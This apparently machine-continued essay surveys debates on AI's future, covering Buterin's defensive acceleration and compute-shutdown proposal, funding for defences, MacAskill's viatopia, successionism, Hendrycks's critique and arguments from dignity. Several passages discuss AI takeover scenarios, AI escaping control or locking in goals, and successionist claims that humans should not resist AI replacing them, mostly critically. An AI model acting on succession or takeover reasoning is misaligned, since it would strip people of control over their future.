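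Even the small benefit of general acceleration can disappear when the defence also has to be made and distributed. Suppose making and distributing it takes two of the defence's seven years, and AI speeds up only research. Cutting research time by 30% then brings the attack forward to year 3.5 and the defence to year 5.5 (3.5 + 2). The gap is still two years, but it starts sooner.

### Buterin's version

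In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) defines his idea of defensive acceleration (d/acc) as building technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, with the political condition that they do not hand more power to central authorities.

The technologies he favours protect against several kinds of threat. Local solar power and food production would keep a village going if a war cut off its supplies. Air filters, wastewater monitoring and quick vaccines protect against disease, and secure software and cryptography protect against hacking. He also likes tools that counter misinformation, such as Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

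He imagines a pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, a software update lets pocket air testers recognise it, and filters remove much of it from indoor air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they are infected, and the disease is gone in two months. The arithmetic is plausible. If filters cut the number of people each patient infects from five to two, and 60% of patients then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8. An epidemic shrinks when that average is below one. However, the filters would have to be installed before the pandemic began.

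Buterin wants these defences to be decentralised partly because central institutions can themselves be a source of danger. He points out that governments funded experiments that made viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the Covid pandemic (its origin remains disputed), and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. He expects that where attack is easy, people will fight until the strongest side rules everyone. But mountains have also sheltered warlords, so easy defence at most helps a society stay free.

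Buterin rejects both extremes in the argument over AI. He thinks giving everyone powerful AI without favouring defence leaves them exposed to whoever attacks first, and central control creates a system the next dictator could seize. In 2023 he asked his followers on three social platforms about a technology too dangerous for general use, and they overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not representative of the public, but many of them like technology and might have been expected to dislike delay.

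### If defence is too slow

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from AI safety researchers, who argued that superintelligence might be only a few years away, leaving too little time to build all these defences. In 2025 he responded by proposing two measures that would allow more time.

The first is legal liability for harm. Buterin would put it mainly on users, who decide what an AI does, but also on the companies that develop or offer it, since many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe. More unusually, he suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and does harm with it. A laboratory would then have a strong reason to secure its DNA synthesiser. Courts would still have to decide how much care is reasonable, because a small laboratory can't be expected to stop an attack that surprised the experts.

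If liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer laptops, would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every industrial chip, so nobody could quietly exempt an army.

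A cut of that size would provide about as much time as he wants. If better methods let developers do three times as much with the same chips each year, they would make up for a 90% cut in 2.1 years and a 99% cut in 4.2. But the scheme can't stop chips that manufacturers sold without the feature. The plan is also meant to avoid concentrated power, yet because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could shut down most of the world's AI, including systems that hospitals had come to rely on.

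In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticises a plan for careful companies to gain time by racing ahead. Under this plan, which the blogger Scott Alexander calls Plan C, they would get as far ahead as possible, pause when AI was about to become truly dangerous, make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin objects that everyone thinks of themselves as the good side, so a race for dominance serves bad aims as readily as good ones. He prefers methods that favour whoever is right, as evidence does in an honest debate.

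Buterin's alternatives include wider access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and splitting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour (EconoTimes, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, 2026). A later EconoTimes report adds cryptographic checks and international oversight. Alexander replied that his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026). The two men therefore disagree mainly about what a careful company should do while there is no pause.

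### Telling defence from attack

Work on safety can also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which drew more money into the race. A supporter of differential development can reply that a project is still worthwhile if it advances the defence more than the attack. For example, a project that advances the defence by a year and the attack by three months shortens the gap by nine months, though researchers rarely know either number in advance.

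Inventors and experts also misjudge which side a technology will help. Richard Gatling, who invented an early machine gun during the American Civil War, wrote that he hoped it would save lives by making large armies unnecessary. Buterin is wary of military technology because someone who builds weapons to help Ukraine can't control who uses them in the next war. But funders don't have to judge every technology. Cautious funders can pay for air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons, and skip difficult cases such as a method for predicting which mutations help a virus spread, which could help both vaccine designers and attackers.

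General-purpose AI is harder to handle, because the same model can find software weaknesses for a criminal or for the company that wrote the software. Unless developers intervene, it speeds up both sides. Developers can let defenders act first, as they did in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld their methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which the discoveries don't affect.

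That defence was ready because the US standards agency had started looking for it in 2016, when it expected quantum computers to break the older methods one day. The agency published its first new standards in 2024, and they turned out to protect against a different kind of attack.

The episode complicates Buterin's case for open models. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their methods secret because they were ahead, and Mowshowitz thinks some discoveries of this kind could be terrifying if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead. Buterin could answer that this secrecy made everyone else's security depend on two companies behaving well. But secrecy seems to be the better protection when a weakness takes years to repair, because an attacker with an open model has to find it only once.

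### Who pays for defence

Even when people agree that a defence is useful, few have a reason to pay for it. Suppose air-cleaning equipment costs a cinema $10,000 a year and prevents $30,000 worth of illness among its customers and the people they would otherwise infect. If cleaner air sells only $4,000 worth of extra tickets, the owner won't buy it. Developers of open-source defences have the same problem, because anyone can use their work without paying.

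Buterin has promoted a method called quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds money to small donations. If donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Under quadratic funding, a hundred people who give $1 each raise $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 raises only $100. Sponsors have limited budgets, so in practice they scale the payments down. One person can also cheat by pretending to be a hundred people. Buterin concedes that the method easily becomes a popularity contest, which neglects unglamorous software that many other programs depend on.

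Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors compare two projects at a time and say which contributed more to a third. AI models compete to predict the answers to comparisons the jurors don't have time to make. He argues that people are bad at judging large totals, citing a study in which they offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Funding for defensive technology varies widely. In 2024 the start-up investor Entrepreneur First offered $250,000 of investment through a programme for such technology. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set aside £59 million for research into AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave $8.5 million to the top three teams in a contest for AI systems that repair software. The finalists' systems found 54 weaknesses the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average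 cost of about $152 a task. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, but much of it may go to curing diseases rather than to defence.

In a 2024 interview, Buterin guessed that many neglected protections against disease would need at most $5 billion of government money, which is what Meta earns from advertising in about eight days.

### Slow institutions and resilience

Research funding won't help much if nobody uses the results. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which rejected treating AI like a separate species.

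Kapoor and colleagues think many AI leaders and some of their fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. The leaders therefore promise a century of progress in a few years, while the critics concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people see the obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed, and resist self-driving cars, for example, even though the cars are safer than human drivers. The three researchers would rather change the institutions. If clinical trials are the main delay for new medicines, the researchers want to know whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators would have to adapt.

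They apply the same thinking to risk. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on making models safe or keeping them from dangerous people. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "the most neglected component today". They have started a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, whose work includes resilience.

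The cryptography case supports them, since the new standards exist and now have to be installed in banks, phones and government offices. In the example where distribution takes two years, halving that time moves the defence from year 5.5 to year 4.5 and cuts the gap from two years to one. Speeding up research equally on both sides would leave the gap at two years.

Slow institutions delay defenders more than attackers. A hospital, for example, can take months to install a software repair. The delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe may therefore hold back AI's benefits more than its harms. This strengthens their case for resilience, but also the case for slowing the most dangerous capabilities, because delaying an attack by a year shortens the time between attack and defence as much as installing the defence a year sooner. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slower pace "can buy valuable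 time", though they don't want preserving the status quo to become a goal in itself.

Resilience may also fail against an AI trying to take over the world, the danger that worries safety researchers most. Buterin argues that such an AI would have to hack computers, release a disease or manipulate people, so ordinary defences against those threats would help. But a superintelligent system might find methods that people have not thought of, much as the models that tested internet cryptography found weaknesses that human experts had missed.

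## What the destination should be

Putting defences in place before attacks would leave people alive and free to choose a future, but it doesn't settle which future they should choose. Some writers want to describe an ideal society and work directly towards it, while others think the worst disasters begin this way. A few want a future that humans wouldn't run.

### Whether to pick an ideal society

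Plato's *Republic* puts philosophers in charge and has its ruling class raise children in common, so that parents don't know which child is theirs. Few readers today would want to live there. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill says this usually happens to utopias, because later generations find obvious mistakes in what their ancestors were sure was a perfect society. He expects the same of any utopia we design now. Utopians who trust their plan also have a reason to hurry, because they see every year of delay as another year in a worse world.

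Karl Popper made the classic case against utopias in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that rebuilding a whole society changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. It also requires a powerful central authority, which will be tempted to silence complaints. He preferred piecemeal engineering, tackling the most urgent evils first through reforms small enough to correct, partly because people who can't agree on an ideal can often agree that a famine is bad. The futurist Kevin Kelly proposes a gentler version called protopia, in which each year is slightly better than the last.

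MacAskill likes much about this approach but thinks it will fail when AI brings many huge problems at once. He thinks it offers no way to rank them and may favour quick benefits, such as rushing toward AI that cures diseases. When he said this on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host objected that an AI that might soon kill everyone is a near-term problem too. MacAskill replied that such a risk is harder to assess than deaths happening now, and that piecemeal thinking can't show which matters more.

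His reply works better against Kelly than against Popper. Popper ranked problems by telling reformers to start with the greatest evils, and his method depends on being able to reverse a step that goes wrong. It may be impossible to reverse the release of a system more intelligent than its makers. A follower of Popper therefore has good reason to want AI to advance slowly, in steps small enough to test, while a follower of Kelly would be more likely to welcome any advance that helped this year.

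### Viatopia

MacAskill's alternative is viatopia, a halfway stage from which society would probably go on to a near-best future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. By "near-best" he means at least 90% as good as the best future people could achieve. He compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground, because a better view will help them even though they don't know where they should end up.

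To describe such a state, he borrows from John Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and free choice of occupation. MacAskill's provisional list for whole societies includes:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- enough coordination to avoid war and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the ability to benefit from trade
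- a very low risk of catastrophe.

He adds conditions that would help a society steer its future. Many futures should remain possible, and people should be able and willing to examine their own values. Better arguments should tend to win public debates, decisions should give people as much of what they value as possible, and all these arrangements should be hard to overthrow.

In the podcast they recorded in February 2026, Wiblin asked MacAskill whether the idea was empty, since it amounts to getting into a good position to reach a good future. MacAskill conceded that it is a framework for organising thought, but said it leads to different advice. A utopian who was sure that only total happiness matters might build an AI to maximise it and hand that AI control, which MacAskill thinks would be very bad. The difference from piecemeal reform is smaller, because reformers also want wealth, knowledge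 and peace. The two differ mainly when speed conflicts with safety. MacAskill would accept cures arriving later if hurrying made a permanently bad future more likely.

At the time of the interview, MacAskill didn't want to pause the training of new models. He thought the leading companies were "surprisingly sensible" and that a pause would let less careful ones catch up. Chips would also pile up during a pause, so progress would be faster if someone broke it. He favoured slowing down once AI starts to automate AI research, because researchers could then study systems just short of the most dangerous ones and use them as assistants. He suggested that a panel of prominent scientists, including sceptics, could declare when that point had come, and that countries would then meet to decide what to do. Given METR's October findings about Anthropic, the time to slow down may already have arrived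 by his test.

### The long reflection and coherent extrapolated volition

MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier proposed a long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia. It requires reaching safety without needless delay and then being very patient. By Bostrom's reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, even a few thousand years of debate would be worthwhile if they made a future of billions of years slightly better.

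In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote well-known warnings about AI, proposed having a machine do much of this work. Under his proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and would act where those wishes agreed. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that understood what Fred wanted would give him box B.

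During a long reflection, living people would change their minds and could notice their own mistakes. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would predict where their thinking would lead. The prediction might take days instead of centuries, but people would have trouble checking it. The result could also depend on whose wishes the AI included and how far it extrapolated them. Yudkowsky later advised against trying this with the first powerful AI. His proposal therefore implies going slowly until developers can reliably give an AI such a goal, after which there would be little reason to wait.

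Both ideas work best if people who think carefully end up agreeing. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he is very unsure how much they would agree. Large groups might converge, or all eight billion people might end up with different views. Agreement might not be enough either, since many people accept the arguments for vegetarianism but still eat meat.

### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

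Viatopia comes from a series of essays by MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, some of them written with Fin Moorhouse. The series separates surviving from flourishing:

expected value of the future = S × F

S is the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value this century. F is how good the future would be if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the best it could achieve. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses an example with a 20% risk to survival, which makes S 80%. If F is 10%, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the maximum. Raising S to 100% would increase the expected value to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Raising F to 100% instead would increase it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. These figures show how much room there is for improvement, but not how hard either improvement would be to achieve.

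F could be low because a good future requires getting many things right at once. Suppose the future's value is the product of five factors, such as how well society treats animals and how well it uses other planets. A society that scores 80% on each reaches only 33% of the maximum (0.8⁵). To reach 90%, it must score about 98% on each. A rich and peaceful society could then lose most of the possible value through one moral mistake that its citizens don't see, just as many citizens of slave-owning societies couldn't see that slavery was terribly wrong. If the factors add instead of multiplying, a society that scores 80% on each reaches 80% of the maximum.

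A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for designs that fly. The question is whether enough powerful people will aim for a good future before lock-in prevents them.

MacAskill thinks lock-in could come soon. A dictator's officials grow old, disagree and sometimes rebel, but AI systems could keep copies of their original goals and enforce a constitution for as long as they had power. Settling space could also cause lock-in. If whoever first reaches other stars claims everything there, people who set out later may never overtake them.

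An example shows when it is worth keeping options open. Suppose one of two possible societies is ideal, the other is worthless, and each is equally likely to be the ideal one. Choosing now gives an expected value of 50% of the ideal. If a period of reflection would find the right one 80% of the time but use up 5% of the value, waiting gives 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Waiting remains better unless there is more than about a 34% chance that someone ends the reflection early and imposes a worthless future. If reflection would succeed only 60% of the time, that limit falls to about 12%.

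The argument for waiting is weaker if what Forethought calls the easy eutopia view is right, and almost any society without poverty, tyranny or needless suffering would be close to the best. MacAskill accepts that viatopia wouldn't be very interesting then, because people would probably reach a good future anyway. The scale used to value futures also matters. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against imagining that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best must be bleak. Our own world might score that low even without its harm and pain, and most people would be delighted to live in that version of it.

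The argument also weakens if lock-in is far off, because people could then correct their mistakes before it happened. There may also be little anyone can do now. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes him as calling this the strongest argument against his approach, and *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes the work as exploratory. A reader of Forethought's newsletter complained that the approach skips ahead to a Star Trek future because it is less messy than the present. This objection applies less to viatopia than to a search for the perfect society, because a low risk of catastrophe is worth having even if humanity never gets near the best future.

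### Problems with viatopia

Viatopia is supposed to suit people with very different ideals, but its list already favours some of them. The list includes material abundance, which a monk who has taken a vow of poverty may think makes a good life harder. Thomas Nagel raised a similar objection to Rawls in 1973, arguing that primary goods help some ways of life more than others, especially individualistic ones. The conditions for steering also favour some ideals. MacAskill mentions religious believers who would find it abhorrent to consider giving up their faith, and a society that trained everyone to question their values would not be neutral toward them. He can fairly reply that the list is provisional and that any alternative would favour someone too, but that reply makes viatopia a broadly liberal ideal rather than a neutral starting point.

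Someone would also have to protect the period of reflection. Robin Hanson criticized the long reflection in 2021 partly because it would need something like a world government to stop people from acting early, and he feared that government would never give up control. Some people who worry about extinction accept concentrated power in exchange for safety, and MacAskill says this isn't "an insane view". He rejects it because any single ruler probably has mistaken values, and the people who fight their way to absolute power are often cruel. A dictator also hears little honest disagreement, which most people need to change their minds.

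If governments take over building superintelligence, MacAskill would rather have a coalition of democracies do it than the United States alone. If each of five countries has an independent 30% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that all five do is only 0.2%, but the chance that at least one does is 83%. So the coalition would probably have to keep working with an authoritarian member inside it. MacAskill thinks it could, because each government would want the AI's rules to forbid helping anyone stage a coup. He is unsure whether such a coalition would be better than private companies under regulation.

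Competition could end the reflection even if nobody seized power. Assadi's evolutionary futures begin this way, with some groups expanding while others are still deliberating. MacAskill's answer is "lock-out", which means fixing a rule that keeps later choices open, such as a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Wiblin pointed out that if lock-in is easy, a dictator can achieve it too, and if it is hard, the protections may not last. Such a ban would have to bind every country and company able to launch a ship, so it would face the same enforcement problems as a worldwide pause on AI.

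MacAskill also doubts that everyone has to agree. Suppose one group cares mainly about the Earth's living things and another wants as many happy lives as possible. The first could look after the Earth while the second settled distant galaxies, and each might get more than 99% of what it wanted. Trade works less well between two groups that both want the galaxies. If they split them equally, each gets 50% of its ideal, so both would prefer a compromise only if each considered it more than half as good as its ideal. *peterbarnett's Shortform* suggests that value is "convex", which would make a blend of two ideals worth less than a simple split. One commenter doubted that Forethought would fill the universe with "compromisium".

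Trade can also reward threats. If people who care about animals pay farmers to close factory farms, someone can threaten to open the worst farm imaginable unless they pay him too. MacAskill calls such extortion his biggest worry about spreading power widely, and he doesn't claim to have solved it.

### The case for letting AI take over

MacAskill leaves open whether AI systems should share power in a viatopia. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the main bearer of intelligence or value.

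In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. They would work for people at first and later leave to seek their own fortunes, while humans would "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps including the workings of individual minds. In *Robot* (1999), he imagined people living comfortably for a time on taxes from fully automated companies. He expected the change within decades and saw no reason to delay it.

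Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, puts more weight on inevitability. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four steps:

1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so people won't agree on how to run the world.
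2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

He concluded that power will pass to AI or to people greatly enhanced by technology. He added that people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and take pride in them.

Even if all four of Sutton's steps are true, they show only who will have power. People accept their children's independence partly because they expect the children to keep caring about some of the same things, and the steps don't show that AI would. They give people a reason to prepare for a transfer of power, but not to speed it up.

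Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. His criteria are conscious experience and the ability to keep developing new powers and forms of value. An AI that spread through the galaxy without feeling anything would not qualify. He supports international coordination and opposes an arms race because a rushed AI could replace humanity without being worthy. At a symposium Faggella organised, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that most people in the room disagreed, which he said was probably true of no other room in the country.

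Faggella's condition is hard to meet because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Until they have one, his view is closer to that of people who want a pause than to Sutton's or to e/acc's goal of using ever more energy.

### Hendrycks against utilitarian successionism

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the larger danger comes from people who sound kinder. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), he attacks total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness minus total suffering and counts every conscious being equally. If AI systems can be happier than people while using less energy, the theory implies that they should get the energy. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gets more pleasure from any resource than anyone else could. Hendrycks thinks AI could become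 such a creature.

He cites estimates by the AI researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally better, and that about 5% accept it because AI would be fitter to survive. He thinks utilitarians at AI companies could do harm even if they never wanted anyone to die. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, an employee might release a system that can take power, believing that the vote would deprive trillions of future AIs of happy lives.

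A utilitarian can answer that the theory gives strong reasons to protect people. An AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals its training had happened to produce, and these might not include anyone's happiness. Replacing people would also gain little, because keeping them takes so few resources. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss giving 99.99% of resources to very happy digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the digital minds feel nothing, and that surviving humans would notice and correct the mistake. Keeping humans would then be worth ten times as much as giving their share to the digital minds.

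Hendrycks replies that nobody can control events precisely enough to guarantee humans their small share. He is right that total utilitarianism would accept some risk of human extinction for a large enough gain, and calculations about keeping humans as insurance don't remove that problem. His evidence about what employees would do is weaker. Critch's percentages are one researcher's estimates, and much of the rest is about which people at the AI companies have worked with, lived with or married members of the effective altruism movement. MacAskill co-founded that movement, yet he opposes handing the world to a utilitarian AI.

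MacAskill has also been developing an alternative that avoids one of the conclusions Hendrycks fears. On his "saturation view", each further copy of the same kind of life adds less value. If each copy were worth half as much as the one before, a trillion identical blissful AIs would be worth less than two blissful lives of different kinds. The best future would contain many kinds of life, which gives a reason to keep humans in it. MacAskill says the view's least appealing feature, by far, is that further suffering of the same kind also counts for less and less.

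Hendrycks's remedy is for the American government to consider blocking the influence of utilitarians inside the companies once AI can do most AI research. That would come late, because MacAskill and many others expect the greatest danger at that stage. A government with the power to do this could also sideline employees who object to building weapons. The essay doesn't propose a speed for AI research, but it implies that nobody should hand over power before the public agrees.

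Hendrycks proposes replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, a theory in which people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on Matthew Adelstein's blog that predates the September essay, argues that the theory fails at its own purpose. Eigenism measures connection by similarity, so if a stranger's child resembled you more than your own child did, you should save the stranger's. By Hendrycks's own illustrative figures, you matter about 360 billion times more to yourself than a foreign stranger does. Hendrycks later criticised Adelstein for wanting to hand control to philosophically reflective AIs, so the two are hardly neutral about each other, but the objection about the child is still a good one.

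People can reject succession without Eigenism. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects it out of a simple preference for one's own kind, like refusing to let anyone replace your family with smarter, kinder people. It could accept very gradual improvement of humans. A successionist might answer that people have used the same preference to excuse slavery and conquest. But refusing to die for strangers is different from enslaving them. A preference for humanity can justify staying alive and keeping a home without justifying cruelty to conscious machines.

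### Starting from flourishing or dignity

Another reply to successionists is that people matter in themselves, not as containers for value. Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that something of equal worth can replace a thing that has a price, but nothing can replace a person, who has dignity. On this view, a happier successor wouldn't make up for the loss of humanity, just as having a more cheerful child wouldn't make up for the death of another.

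Pope Leo XIV starts from a religious version of this idea, that God gives every person dignity. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who defended workers' rights in 1891 during the industrial revolution. He said AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". In a message to AI developers that November, he wrote that "every design choice expresses a vision of humanity". He also refused to authorize an AI version of himself that anyone could have had a private audience with.

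Leo's approach restricts what people do with AI more than how fast it improves. It gives no reason to slow the search for new antibiotics. But the speed at which AI replaces workers matters a great deal under this approach, because a town that loses its main employer over twenty years can adapt in ways that it can't if the jobs disappear in one year. People who don't share Leo's faith can accept most of these conclusions, but they need another explanation of where dignity comes from and must decide whether a conscious AI would have dignity. If so, that would rule out treating the AI as mere property, but it still wouldn't permit the AI to replace anyone.

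The 2026 paper "Positive Alignment" treats flourishing as the aim of AI and preventing harm as only part of that aim. A good tutor, for example, never insults a pupil and also leaves the pupil able to work alone. This aim favours progress on some abilities over others. A company that adopted it would put less effort into keeping people in conversation and more into finding out whether their lives had improved six months later. It would have to release new products slowly enough to see those results.

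Flourishing is hard to measure, and wealth is a poor substitute for it. In 2025 the Global Flourishing Study published its first results from a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories. It asked about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Indonesia ranked highest and Japan, a much richer country, lowest. The results suggest that an AI boom could make a country much richer without making its people think their lives were going well. They don't prove that Indonesians live better, because people in different cultures may answer such questions differently.

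An AI that promotes flourishing also needs some idea of what is good for its user, and the user may not share it. MacAskill imagines a range from a hammer, which does whatever its owner wants, to an AI with goals entirely its own. He prefers a point in between, where an AI helps people think through an ethical problem without pushing a particular moral theory. Wiblin suspects that many people would still find this creepy, especially if the AI's makers had different values from theirs. The risk grows if one company's assistant advises most of the population, because a small bias in its advice could then move a whole society in a direction few of its users had chosen.
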